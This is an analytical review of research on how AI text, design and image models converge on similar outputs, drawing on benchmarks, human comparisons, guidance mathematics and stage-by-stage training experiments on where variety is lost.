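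The stricter baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it using responses that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the original models. For each of 15 prompts, the language model Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 responses by their core idea. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings, and the researchers compared responses from different groups.

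| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups (algorithm) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt and model, whatever the idea | above 0.8 | 61% |

The last row comes from a run in the original study that used min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues note that ordinary sampling gives figures at least as high. Scores above 0.8 are over a thousand times as common as expected from the different-prompt baseline, and 1.9 to 3.1 times as common as in pairs with different ideas.

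That effect is much smaller, but not negligible. If every pair of answers expressing the same idea scores above 0.8, along with 20% of pairs expressing different ideas, then about 51% of pairs must share an idea for 61% of all pairs to score above 0.8. If 32% of different-idea pairs score above 0.8, the share is about 43%. In either case, the share is higher if some same-idea pairs score below 0.8. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different sets of models, but it suggests that a model giving two answers to one of these queries repeats its idea about half the time.

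The baseline also differs greatly from prompt to prompt. With the algorithm's groups, the typical similarity between different ideas was as low as 0.26 for one prompt and as high as 0.90 for another, so no single threshold can mark convergence for every prompt. Even within a prompt, similarity doesn't reliably identify shared ideas. A pair of answers with the same idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time.

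Two answers can receive a high similarity score even when they contradict each other. In an example from the appendix of *Artificial Hivemind*, models had to summarise the Nissan R390, a racing car. One answer describes a rally car with a six-cylinder engine and another describes a Le Mans car with a V8, yet their similarity is 0.855. The embedding mostly reflects that both are short, admiring paragraphs about a rare Nissan.

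The stricter baseline has its own weakness because it also consists of model output. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, the baseline is too high, and comparing against it understates the convergence. Style seems to add almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, since answers to different prompts scored 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Testing whether style adds similarity when the topic is the same would require human answers to the same prompts.

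### The river metaphor

In its best-known result, *Artificial Hivemind* plots 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models, as points on a plane. The points form two main groups, one in which time is a river and one in which it is a weaver. The plot uses principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and added eleven other topics, such as love, food and the internet. The two plotted directions contained only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, and 18% to 19% for the original models' metaphors about time, so a plot like this can make a complicated set of answers look simple. Clustering algorithms applied to more of the dimensions found anywhere from 4 to 52 clusters per topic, depending on the method. This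 is evidence against there being exactly two, but the range is too wide to show much about how many ideas there are. When the researchers sampled the original responses to match the size of their own set, two of the three methods found no more than three clusters.

Labeling each metaphor by what it compares time to gives better evidence here. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the 2,150 responses from the original models. Weaving appeared in 13.6% of the new responses and 3.3% of the original ones, where it was less common than the comparison of time to a thief. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

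The models look no more original after that correction. Most of the rare answers in the new set come from five models that often listed several options, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. Among responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, so two people who each received one of these responses at random would both get a river about 72% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they think the shape of the distribution matters because the rare alternatives show that models can already produce other metaphors, and changing the prompt might be enough to elicit them.

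Time is also an unusually favourable example. Claude Fable 5 labelled 100 responses on each of the twelve topics, and the share that expressed the most common idea varied threefold between topics.

| Topic | Share with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 72% | 1.6 |
| Time | 68% | 1.6 |
| The internet | 63% | 2.4 |
| Travel | 42% | 3.0 |
| Hope | 24% | 4.4 |
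| Nature | 23% | 4.9 |

In a sample of 15 models and 100 responses, even the most varied topics have an effective number of ideas below five. But variety differs greatly between requests for a metaphor about nature and requests for one about time, so a single famous example cannot represent both.

By the original measure, newer models' answers are no more varied. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805 in the new set, which includes Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the measurement but dispute what it means.

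The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages its critics quote. They quote the claim that the responses "form just two primary clusters", but the current caption describes only the plot, referring to two visually prominent regions in the two-dimensional projection. Another caption now describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". On both points, the current wording is close to what the critics say the evidence supports, and the 79% figure is unchanged.

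Neither study compares the models with people. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a model that keeps using it may have collapsed or may be reproducing a very common human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

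### One-word answers from 105 models

Very short answers can be compared without a measure of similarity, because they either match or they don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Its October 2026 version covers 96 prompts and 105 models, up from 31 and 44 in the earlier versions. Each model normally answered each prompt eight times, at a requested temperature of 1.0 and with no other instructions. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants, then counted exact matches.

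Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. Answers varied more in other categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

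Models agree more than word frequency alone would predict. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables that models named. Parikh calculated that if models picked among the same answers in proportion to how often the words occur in English, the most common answer to a question would make up 12% of responses on average, but it actually makes up 63%. Models that do not give the most common answer also tend to agree on the alternative. When a model asked for a condiment did not say ketchup, it said mustard 91% of the time.

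To compare how unusual individual models' answers are, Parikh scores each answer as −log₂ of the share of all other models' answers that match it, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave, and averages the scores for each model. An answer that matches half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and each further bit halves that share. Model averages ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Small and lightly tuned models generally gave the most unusual answers. They do not cause the agreement between models, because answers from the 87 models from major labs were slightly more concentrated than those from the full set.

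A high score alone doesn't show whether a model varies its answers to the same prompt, has unusual default answers, or both. Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs when asked for a cheese and mango in all eight when asked for a fruit, while most other models favour cheddar and apple. DeepSeek V3.2 gave the same answer eight times in only 7 of the 96 categories, and much of its unusualness disappeared at a temperature of 0. A user who reruns a prompt would notice the difference between these two models.

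The late-2026 models in the census show no general move towards variety. GPT models became more conventional, going from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conventional, as did Claude until Opus 4.5. Some later Claude releases are less conventional, with Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98 bits and Opus 5.5 at 1.35. Parikh separated small models from large ones within each family and found no clear trend across the six families as a whole.

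The scores depend partly on how companies serve their models. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning. The models' access routes also did not always apply the requested temperature. When it was set to 0, 47 of the 105 models showed no drop in variety. The scores therefore describe products as people use them, and training only partly explains the results.

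A one-word answer shows which option a model selects when many would do, without interference from style or length, but it can't show whether two stories or two pieces of advice are alike. A model that always names the oak may still write varied stories about forests, because a story involves many choices it can vary. The one-word limit does not seem to create the agreement, since oak still came first in 95% of replies without it. However, models asked for a painter in one word mostly said Picasso, while free replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh. The ranking of models also changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two versions.

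### How varied people's answers are

For 20 of the census categories, Parikh could compare the models with norms that psychologists collected from American undergraduates around 2004. The norms record the first example each person gave. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of human responses and 69% of model responses, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Some answers that were common among people were rare among the models. For example, orange was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared in 3 of 828 model answers.

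Each person answered once, whereas the models answered repeatedly, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The students were also listing as many examples as they could, while the models had to name just one. That difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the gap's exact size is uncertain.

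In one of the two exceptions, people's answers were more concentrated than the models'. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers and mostly divided their answers among Japan, France and Canada. More varied answers are therefore not always more like people's. People's answers reflect who they are and where they live, while a model without information about the user has no such basis for favoring one country.

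Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, ran a more closely matched comparison, giving standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. Their main analysis used seven models from different developers. In the Alternative Uses Test, respondents list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers. In Forward Flow, they start from a word and give a chain of up to 20 associations. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

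They scored originality by how far a participant's answers were from the prompt or, in tests that ask for lists of words, from each other. They separately measured the distance between different participants' answers as one minus the cosine similarity.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
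| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, and slightly more original on two of the three tests. But the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were. A reader would notice this similarity only by comparing answers from several models.

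Format explains part of the gap in the Alternative Uses Test. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, so the difference shrank by about half. Format can hardly explain the results of the Divergent Association Task, because everyone in that task lists ten single words. Telling the models to be bold and original also narrowed the gap but did not close it.

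The human participants came from an online service, so some may have used chatbots to answer, the same worry that ended the pilot by Schaeffer and colleagues. Wenger and Kenett used attention checks, removed 12 suspicious participants, and compared the rest with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were widespread. The two groups' answers were about equally varied. Any undetected chatbot answers would probably have made the human answers look more uniform, narrowing the gap between humans and models.

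Models from the same family were hardly more alike than unrelated ones. On an extended list of objects, the average distance was 0.441 among five Llama models and 0.445 among models from different developers. The census did find a family effect in rare answers. Of the 93 models with others from their family in the panel, 56 were most similar to one of those, compared with about 43 expected from their general tendencies. These family similarities are much smaller than the similarities among nearly all models.

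Both comparisons with people use short, structured answers, and the models that Wenger and Kenett tested are now old. The evidence for longer text is less direct. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) had models continue conversations from Reddit. In every pair it tested, the base model's continuations varied more in both wording and meaning than those of the version trained to follow instructions. Base models learn only to match human text, so if assistants were just reproducing the habits of human writers, they should be about as varied as base models. But the base models' variety may not match that of people. There is still no reliable set of human answers to compare with for the stories, slogans and advice in the original 100 queries.

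## Different requests, similar interfaces and pictures

To find out whether a model adapts to different requests, researchers have to change the request and measure how much the output changes. They have done this most carefully for page designs.

### Two businesses, one design

Design Creativity Bench, which Rusia and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 80 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of screen, but the product, brand and sample content differ. The tasks cover listings, dashboards, tables, multi-step forms, detail pages and settings. One prompt, for a mortgage lender, gives a borrower's name, an address, a purchase price of $420,000 and a few other figures. All 160 prompts leave the colours, fonts and layout to the model.

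Each of the fifteen models, from ten companies, designed one web page per prompt, for a total of 2,400 pages. The benchmark has three scores. "Creative range" is how much a model's two designs in a pair differ, so it measures how responsive the model is to the prompt. "Originality" is how much a model's designs differ from those of other companies' models for the same prompt, so it is the opposite of inter-model homogeneity. "Appropriateness" is the share of a prompt's requirements that a design meets, such as showing the correct purchase price or having a button that leads to the next step.

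Comparing two pages is harder than comparing two texts. A product card is the same design element whatever product it shows, but reordering the parts of a page changes the design even if every word stays the same. Ordinary embeddings barely distinguish these two kinds of change. When UIClip, an embedding model for screenshots, compared parts of a page before and after an edit, the median similarity was 0.996 for superficial edits, such as new text, and 0.990 for structural ones, such as deleting an element. Rusia and colleagues trained an extra layer on tens of thousands of such edits, which moved the medians further apart, to 0.954 and 0.862.

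Their software then divides each page into sections, such as navigation bars and tables, and matches each section with any similar one on the other page. The matches, weighted by size and prominence, make up 90% of the similarity score, and the colour palette is the other 10%. A pair's distinctiveness is one minus its similarity. The score therefore mostly reflects layout, so two pages with the same structure but different colours and fonts count as largely the same design.

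To check the embedding score, three reviewers looked at two pairs of designs at a time and chose the pair whose designs were more alike. In the 80 cases with a clear verdict, the score agreed with the reviewers 82.5% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 85.0% of the time. In a second test, people judged whether each of 100 pairs contained two distinct designs or a rehash of one. A distinct pair scored as more different than a rehashed pair about 85% of the time. Grok 4.6, a language model, matched the three reviewers' choices more often than the embedding score did (88.5%). But when the researchers edited pages step by step to make them more or less alike, the embedding score moved steadily in the right direction in all 18 series, while Grok's scores did so in 15.

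| Designs compared | Average distinctiveness |
|---|---|
| One model, the two prompts in a pair | 0.581 |
| Two companies' models, same prompt | 0.592 |
| A person and a model, same prompt | 0.764 |
| One model, two unrelated tasks | 0.811 |
| Human designs, the two prompts in a pair | 0.902 |

Changing the business in the prompt changes a model's design about as much as switching to another company's model. Human designs for paired prompts differed more than a single model's designs for unrelated tasks. Individual models had creative ranges from 0.472 to 0.634, and none came close to the human figure.

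GPT-6 Astra has the highest originality of the fifteen models (0.646) and the lowest creative range (0.472). It has its own layout style, which it uses for most businesses. Kimi K3 has the lowest originality (0.547) but an above-average range (0.615). Across all fifteen models, the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). Someone comparing designs from several models for one brief might pick GPT-6 Astra's as the most original, and would notice the repetition only on a second project.

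The benchmark's overall ranking would encourage that choice. Its diversity component is 90% originality and 10% creative range, which helps put GPT-6 Astra first. Rusia and colleagues reason that users want a page that looks unlike the AI-made pages already in use, and they estimate from usage data that about one in ten of those pages comes from the user's own model. That weighting is reasonable for a business that wants to stand out, but creative range should count for much more than 10% if the business wants a page suited to its customers. However, a model that rearranged its layouts at random would also score well on creative range.

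The repeated designs still met most of the requirements, between 93.4% and 99.2% for each of the fifteen models, compared with 98.0% for the human designs. Rusia and colleagues scored another eighteen models, and several of these produced more varied designs but met fewer of the requirements. Seed 1.6 Flash had an originality of 0.810, higher than the human designs, but met only 73.7% of the requirements. Command A+ had the widest creative range of any model, 0.753, and met 80.0%. Some of the extra variety probably comes from parts missing from the designs.

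The human figure of 0.902 is probably too high a standard for a single model. It comes from several designers, and the study did not measure how much one designer repeats from one client to the next. The designers could also adapt existing designs from public galleries, which supplied some of the variety. The models had no gallery or instruction to be different, and they used their default sampling settings. The study therefore compares a common way of designing with a common way of using a model. A fairer test would give both briefs to the same designer and give the models the same references.

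All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI products for interface design and front-end development, so the company has an interest in showing that general-purpose models produce repetitive designs. One of the galleries was also Kombai's own. However, the company has published its scoring method and human checks in detail, and a single designer would have to repeat a great deal to close the gap between 0.581 and 0.902.

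Some of the sameness predates generative models. *The Default Is Not a Design Decision* (hipuku, 2026) cites a 2021 study that used computer vision to compare websites from 2003 to 2019. Layouts became more alike after 2007, and the average distance between sites fell by more than 30%. Models trained on the web learn these conventions, many of which are useful. For example, people applying for a mortgage probably prefer a conventional form to an inventive one.

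### How a house style forms and moves

People often complain about how AI-made pages look rather than how they are laid out. In *The web is losing its personality*, Shadeed takes a home page that Claude designed for an invented finance company and swaps in the text and colours of a coffee roaster and then a dry cleaner. When the page is blurred, a reader can't tell which business it is for. Because Shadeed made the swaps, the example illustrates a design that isn't specific to the business, but it doesn't show that Claude would have given all three businesses the same one.

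Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) that a language model given no design guidance will nearly always produce a landing page with the Inter font, purple gradients on a white background and little animation. It attributes this to "distributional convergence", meaning that a model without directions samples the most probable choices, which are the safe, inoffensive ones that dominate the web pages in its training data.

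That explanation attributes the default to the data rather than to raters or preference tuning, but Anthropic offers no experiment to support it. It also fits the next default less well. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a persistent house style of warm cream backgrounds, serif headlines, italics for emphasis, and terracotta or amber accents. The web did not switch from purple to cream between the two models, so if the frequency of styles online were the whole explanation, the default should have stayed roughly the same. Something else in the training probably changed it, but the guide doesn't identify what.

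People outside Anthropic noticed the new style too. In a 2026 New Yorker article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic*, Kyle Chayka connects it with the spread of Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool. Chayka lists beige and cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents and large italicised serifs, which matches Anthropic's own description almost item by item, and adds widely spaced subheadings and bars of text like a news ticker. Neither source counts how often the style appears. *The Claude Aesthetic* expresses dismay at the mention of off-white backgrounds and orange accents, and observes that people now try to remove any trace of AI from their work, whether a person or a machine put it there. A designer who chose cream years ago can now appear to have used a default.

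Anthropic says the style suits restaurants, hotels and portfolios but not dashboards, financial products or healthcare. Telling Opus 4.8 to avoid it with instructions such as "don't use cream" tends to move the model to another fixed palette. The earlier post reported something similar with fonts. Its typography instructions recommend Space Grotesk as one alternative to Inter, but its longer general prompt warns Claude against converging on Space Grotesk.

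Banning a model's default palette can produce a new default without adding variety. Suppose a model uses cream for 90% of pages, slate grey for 9% and other palettes for the remaining 1%. If a ban removes cream and leaves the rest in proportion, slate grey's share rises to 90%.

Anthropic recommends two remedies, the first of which is to specify a concrete alternative. Its sample brief, for a supplement brand, lists five exact colours, the corner radius of the buttons, the style of lettering and the order of the sections. This is more prescriptive than the company's advice in 2025, when it considered exact colour codes too rigid and advised against them. A detailed specification supplies intent that a short prompt leaves out. It is most useful to people who already know what they want and can describe it in a designer's terms, and the mortgage lender may do neither.

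The second remedy is to have the model propose four visual directions before it builds anything, and let the user pick one. Each direction consists of a background colour, an accent colour, a typeface and a one-line reason. This is easier for the user, who only has to recognise a suitable option. Anthropic reports that the directions differ meaningfully from run to run, but gives no measurements. Even if the four directions differ from each other, the model could still propose much the same four for a lender as for a music school.

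Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* gives the same two remedies for a default style but doesn't describe the style. Sonnet 5 rejects requests with a non-default temperature or top-p, so developers can no longer use those settings to get more varied designs. Anthropic recommends the four proposals instead.

The guides for newer models contain less about design. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has no section on it, and the overview in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists design defaults as a topic only for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. This could mean that the cream style has faded, but it does not show that newer models adapt well to the brief. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had creative ranges of 0.574 and 0.589 in the benchmark, close to the average for all fifteen models. The cream style could have faded without changing these scores much, because colour has so little weight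 in them.

Anthropic also publishes a set of design instructions that Claude can load when it builds a page. The copy in Tessl's *Frontend Design* lists five clusters of traits that appear in AI-generated designs regardless of subject:

- a cream background with a serif headline and a terracotta accent, often close to the accent colour that Anthropic uses for Claude itself
- a near-black background with one bright green or red accent
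- a newspaper-like layout with thin lines and dense columns
- identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows
- stock details such as small capitalised labels above headings and arrows after links.

An earlier copy, also titled *Frontend Design*, lists only the first three. The longer list may reflect new habits or just closer observation. In the current version, Claude has to write a short design plan, work through a similar prompt to see whether it would produce a similar plan, and revise anything generic before writing code. This is close to the benchmark's paired comparison, except that the model judges its own responsiveness and may miss habits a reviewer would notice.

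OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions*, written for GPT-5.5, are also meant to steer the model away from common defaults in generated interfaces. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) suggests that users who can't put what they want into words point the model to an existing design they like. The human designers in the benchmark had similar help.

### Why image generators trade variety for a closer match

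Image generators also have defaults, and many have a setting that trades variety for a closer match to the prompt. It controls classifier-free guidance, a technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced for diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, using a network's estimate of the noise. During training, developers blank out the prompt for a random share of the pictures, so the same network learns to estimate the noise with or without a prompt.

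To generate a picture, the software computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them. Write z for the noisy picture, x for the prompt and ε for the estimated noise. The guided estimate is

ε_guided = ε(z) + w · (ε(z, x) − ε(z))

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it uses the ordinary estimate for that prompt. Higher values push the picture further in whatever direction the prompt suggests. (Some papers number the scale differently, so that 0 means no extra guidance.)

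The noise estimate points away from probable pictures, in proportion to the slope of the log-probability. Mixing two estimates therefore amounts to mixing two log-probabilities, and the guided model aims for pictures y with probability proportional to p(y)^(1−w) · p(y|x)^w. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x)/p(y) is proportional to p(x|y), the probability of the prompt given the picture. This gives

p_w(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p(x|y)^(w−1)

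The second factor is large for pictures that leave little doubt about what the prompt was. Suppose that someone asks for "a lighthouse", and that the model at w = 1 produces a close view of a lighthouse 45% of the time, a harbour with a lighthouse in it 45% of the time, and a picture with no lighthouse 10% of the time. Suppose also that p(x|y) is 0.8 for the close view, 0.4 for the harbour and 0.04 for the failure, since someone describing the harbour might well mention the boats instead. The formula gives these shares:

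| Guidance scale | Close view | Harbour | No lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| w = 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.04% |
| w = 7.5 | 98.9% | 1.1% | almost 0% |

At w = 3 the failures have nearly vanished, which is why developers use guidance. At w = 7.5, long a common default in software for the image generator Stable Diffusion, the harbour has nearly vanished too, although it was a good answer. The calculation is only approximate for real generators, because they combine the estimates at every noise level and the steps together do not produce exactly the distribution in the formula.

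The result has the same form as the optimum for preference tuning, where the reward is log p(x|y) and the penalty strength β is 1/(w − 1), so w = 7.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.15. Unlike preference tuning, guidance applies when the model generates a picture, so a user whose software exposes the setting can lower it to get more variety, but with more failures.

Guidance makes the pictures for a single prompt less diverse, but it should not by itself make different prompts produce similar pictures. It favours features that make the prompt easy to guess from the picture, which tends to push the pictures for "a lighthouse" and "a cathedral" further apart and, if anything, raises responsiveness to the prompt.

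Preference tuning of an image generator can reduce both the variety within a subject and the differences between subjects if raters like certain looks whatever the subject. In an invented example, a generator uses warm, golden light in 20% of its pictures of hospital corridors and 40% of its pictures of cafés. If 60% of raters prefer the golden version of either scene, then at β = 0.1 tuning multiplies the odds of golden light by about 58. The shares rise to 94% and 97%, so nearly every picture has the same light and the difference in lighting between the two scenes almost disappears. The strength of this effect in practice depends on how much raters' tastes vary with the subject. If raters disliked golden light in hospitals but liked it in cafés, tuning would push the two scenes apart.

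### When pictures become prompts

Different prompts can also lead to similar pictures when a system feeds its outputs back into itself. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had the image generator Stable Diffusion XL make a picture from a prompt and the model LLaVA describe it. The description became the next prompt, and this repeated for 100 rounds. They used an algorithm to select 100 starting prompts that were as different from each other as possible, and ran each one at seven temperature settings for LLaVA, making 700 runs.

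One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The final descriptions had an average cosine distance of about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting prompts. The starting prompts had an average distance of 0.90 from each other, so a final description was almost as different from its own starting prompt as two unrelated starting prompts were from each other.

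Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when each picture depends only on the latest description, because the mutual information between the original prompt and the current picture can never increase from one round to the next. If each round had a 90% chance of keeping the original subject, the subject would remain after 20 rounds only 12% of the time. Giving the image generator the original prompt in every round would remove this limit.

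More surprisingly, many runs finished with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors or city streets at night, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music". Temperature affected how much the descriptions changed from round to round, but similar motifs appeared at every setting.

Hintze and colleagues count twelve motifs, but that number is doubtful. They used k-means, which divides any data into as many groups as the user requests, and chose the number beyond which adding more groups helped little. The method found 14 to 20 groups at individual temperatures but only 12 when they pooled all the runs. They took the lower number as a sign that runs at different temperatures reach the same motifs. But pooling can't make motifs disappear, so if the groups were real, the combined set would contain at least as many as any part of it. The twelve groups are also broad,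 and include sport, food, industrial scenes and animals. The pictures in the paper support the claim that many runs drift towards stock imagery, but not that all of them end in nearly the same place.

Hintze and colleagues again found a drift toward clusters of similar pictures when they tried all combinations of four image generators and four describing models, with 40 starting prompts for each combination. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed per round, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2%. A description leaves out most of what is in a picture, and the image generator must fill the gaps, much as it does with a user's short prompt. All of these models are now old. The experiment is also weak evidence about what happens when someone types a prompt once and looks at the result, because that person sees only the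 first round.

Hintze and colleagues compare the drift in their loops to experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories or drawings along a chain and gradually changed them to fit their own expectations. Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026), in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, consider this comparison short-sighted. They argue that the images the loops end on reflect whose pictures are in the training data, which overrepresents Western and commercial images. They add that people can deliberately look for unfamiliar material, whereas a model can't choose what it learns from. The two accounts are compatible, since any such chain drifts towards what its members expect, and a model's equivalent of expectations comes from its training data.

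Safir and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a user's intent was lost without any loop. They tried to reproduce works by the Bangladeshi painter S. M. Sultan with the image generator DALL·E 3. The pictures badly misrepresented everyday things such as the boti (a kitchen blade) and the gamcha (a cotton cloth), and changed the paintings' story. Long, detailed prompts, prompts in the artists' own language and help from ChatGPT did not solve the problem. The study covers one painter and one older model, and its evidence is qualitative. But the prompts were already detailed, so asking the user for more information would not have been enough. Generating more versions would also have helped little unless the model could draw a boti in some of them.

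## Training experiments that trace where variety is lost

Every stage of training affects a finished model's outputs, so researchers can't tell from the outputs alone which stage made them similar. They investigate by comparing checkpoints saved between stages or by training copies of a model on different data.

Early work shows how easily lost variety can be blamed on the wrong training stage. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that answers from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that followed instructions, were far less varied than its base model's. Asked "are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same evasive answer every time, and asked for a random number up to 100, it most often chose 97. The post originally blamed RLHF, but a correction now explains that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*,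 reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, and that models trained with RLHF showed less collapse. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, then ran a controlled comparison on a model that summarises Reddit posts. RLHF made repeated summaries of the same post much less varied than SFT did, and summaries of different posts slightly less varied.

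Kirk and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input, but their results may suggest the opposite. If distance is one minus the cosine, the average distance between outputs for different prompts is the sum of two parts: the average distance between outputs for the same prompt, and half the mean squared distance between the prompts' average embeddings. If, for example, RLHF lowered the total from 0.90 to 0.88 and the first part from 0.30 to 0.15, the second part would rise from 0.60 to 0.73. The model's outputs would be more alike overall, yet it would respond more to its input. The actual results similarly show a small drop across inputs and a large one within them.

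Kirk and colleagues also raised the KL penalty, but variety among outputs for the same input fell instead of rising. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimum and suggests that some of the loss of variety comes from the training process itself. They found no meaningful differences in variety when they tested models that follow general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

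### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Karouzos and colleagues traced variety through 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with seven billion parameters. The Think models, which reason before they answer, and the Instruct models, which answer directly, both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. Six other models, called RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed any reasoning and measured the average embedding distance between 16 final answers to each prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance.

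| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row doesn't show that variety partly recovered during SFT. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had only 38% of the original variety left, and raised that to 62%. SFT therefore removed most of the variety when it was used to train the Think model, but restored about two-fifths of the loss when it was used to train the Instruct model.

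Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two related models generated the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from several sources, including three versions of GPT. A model trained to imitate two similar models will presumably produce text like theirs. But the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added requests to outside software, and no run changed only the number of sources. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tested the effect of diversity more directly by comparing diverse and similar SFT examples, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. The model trained on diverse examples gave correct answers that shared fewer word pairs with one another, although this measures wording and not the method of solution.

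The amount of SFT also affects variety. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a model's token entropy was 0.184 after moderate SFT and 0.024 after excessive SFT. Its first-try score on a mathematics test barely rose, from 15.2% to 15.8%.

DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line, probably because the Think models had little variety left to lose. The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting model, slightly increasing variety in the Think line but reducing it further in the Instruct line. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct line lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning alone.

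The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless by itself, because training that barely changes a model's results can be expected to leave its variety intact too. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Losses were larger in other experiments. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a mathematics model's answers much more than SFT did. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the loss spreads to problems the model has not yet solved, where repeating an answer is least useful. The type of reward also seems to matter, since the RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those trained on code kept 88%.

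Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes answers less varied. When they made the Think models answer directly, accuracy fell by 8% to 32%, depending on the task, but variety hardly changed, apart from a small increase on stories. Users therefore can't recover the lost variety by switching reasoning off. In the one-word census, commercial models did give more unusual answers without reasoning, but answers can be unusual and still be similar to one another.

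### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the variety a base model loses in training is variety among wrong answers, which users don't want. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the drop in variety among all answers, then what share of that drop remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set format, so most of the loss there was in the variety of correct answers. It was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another.

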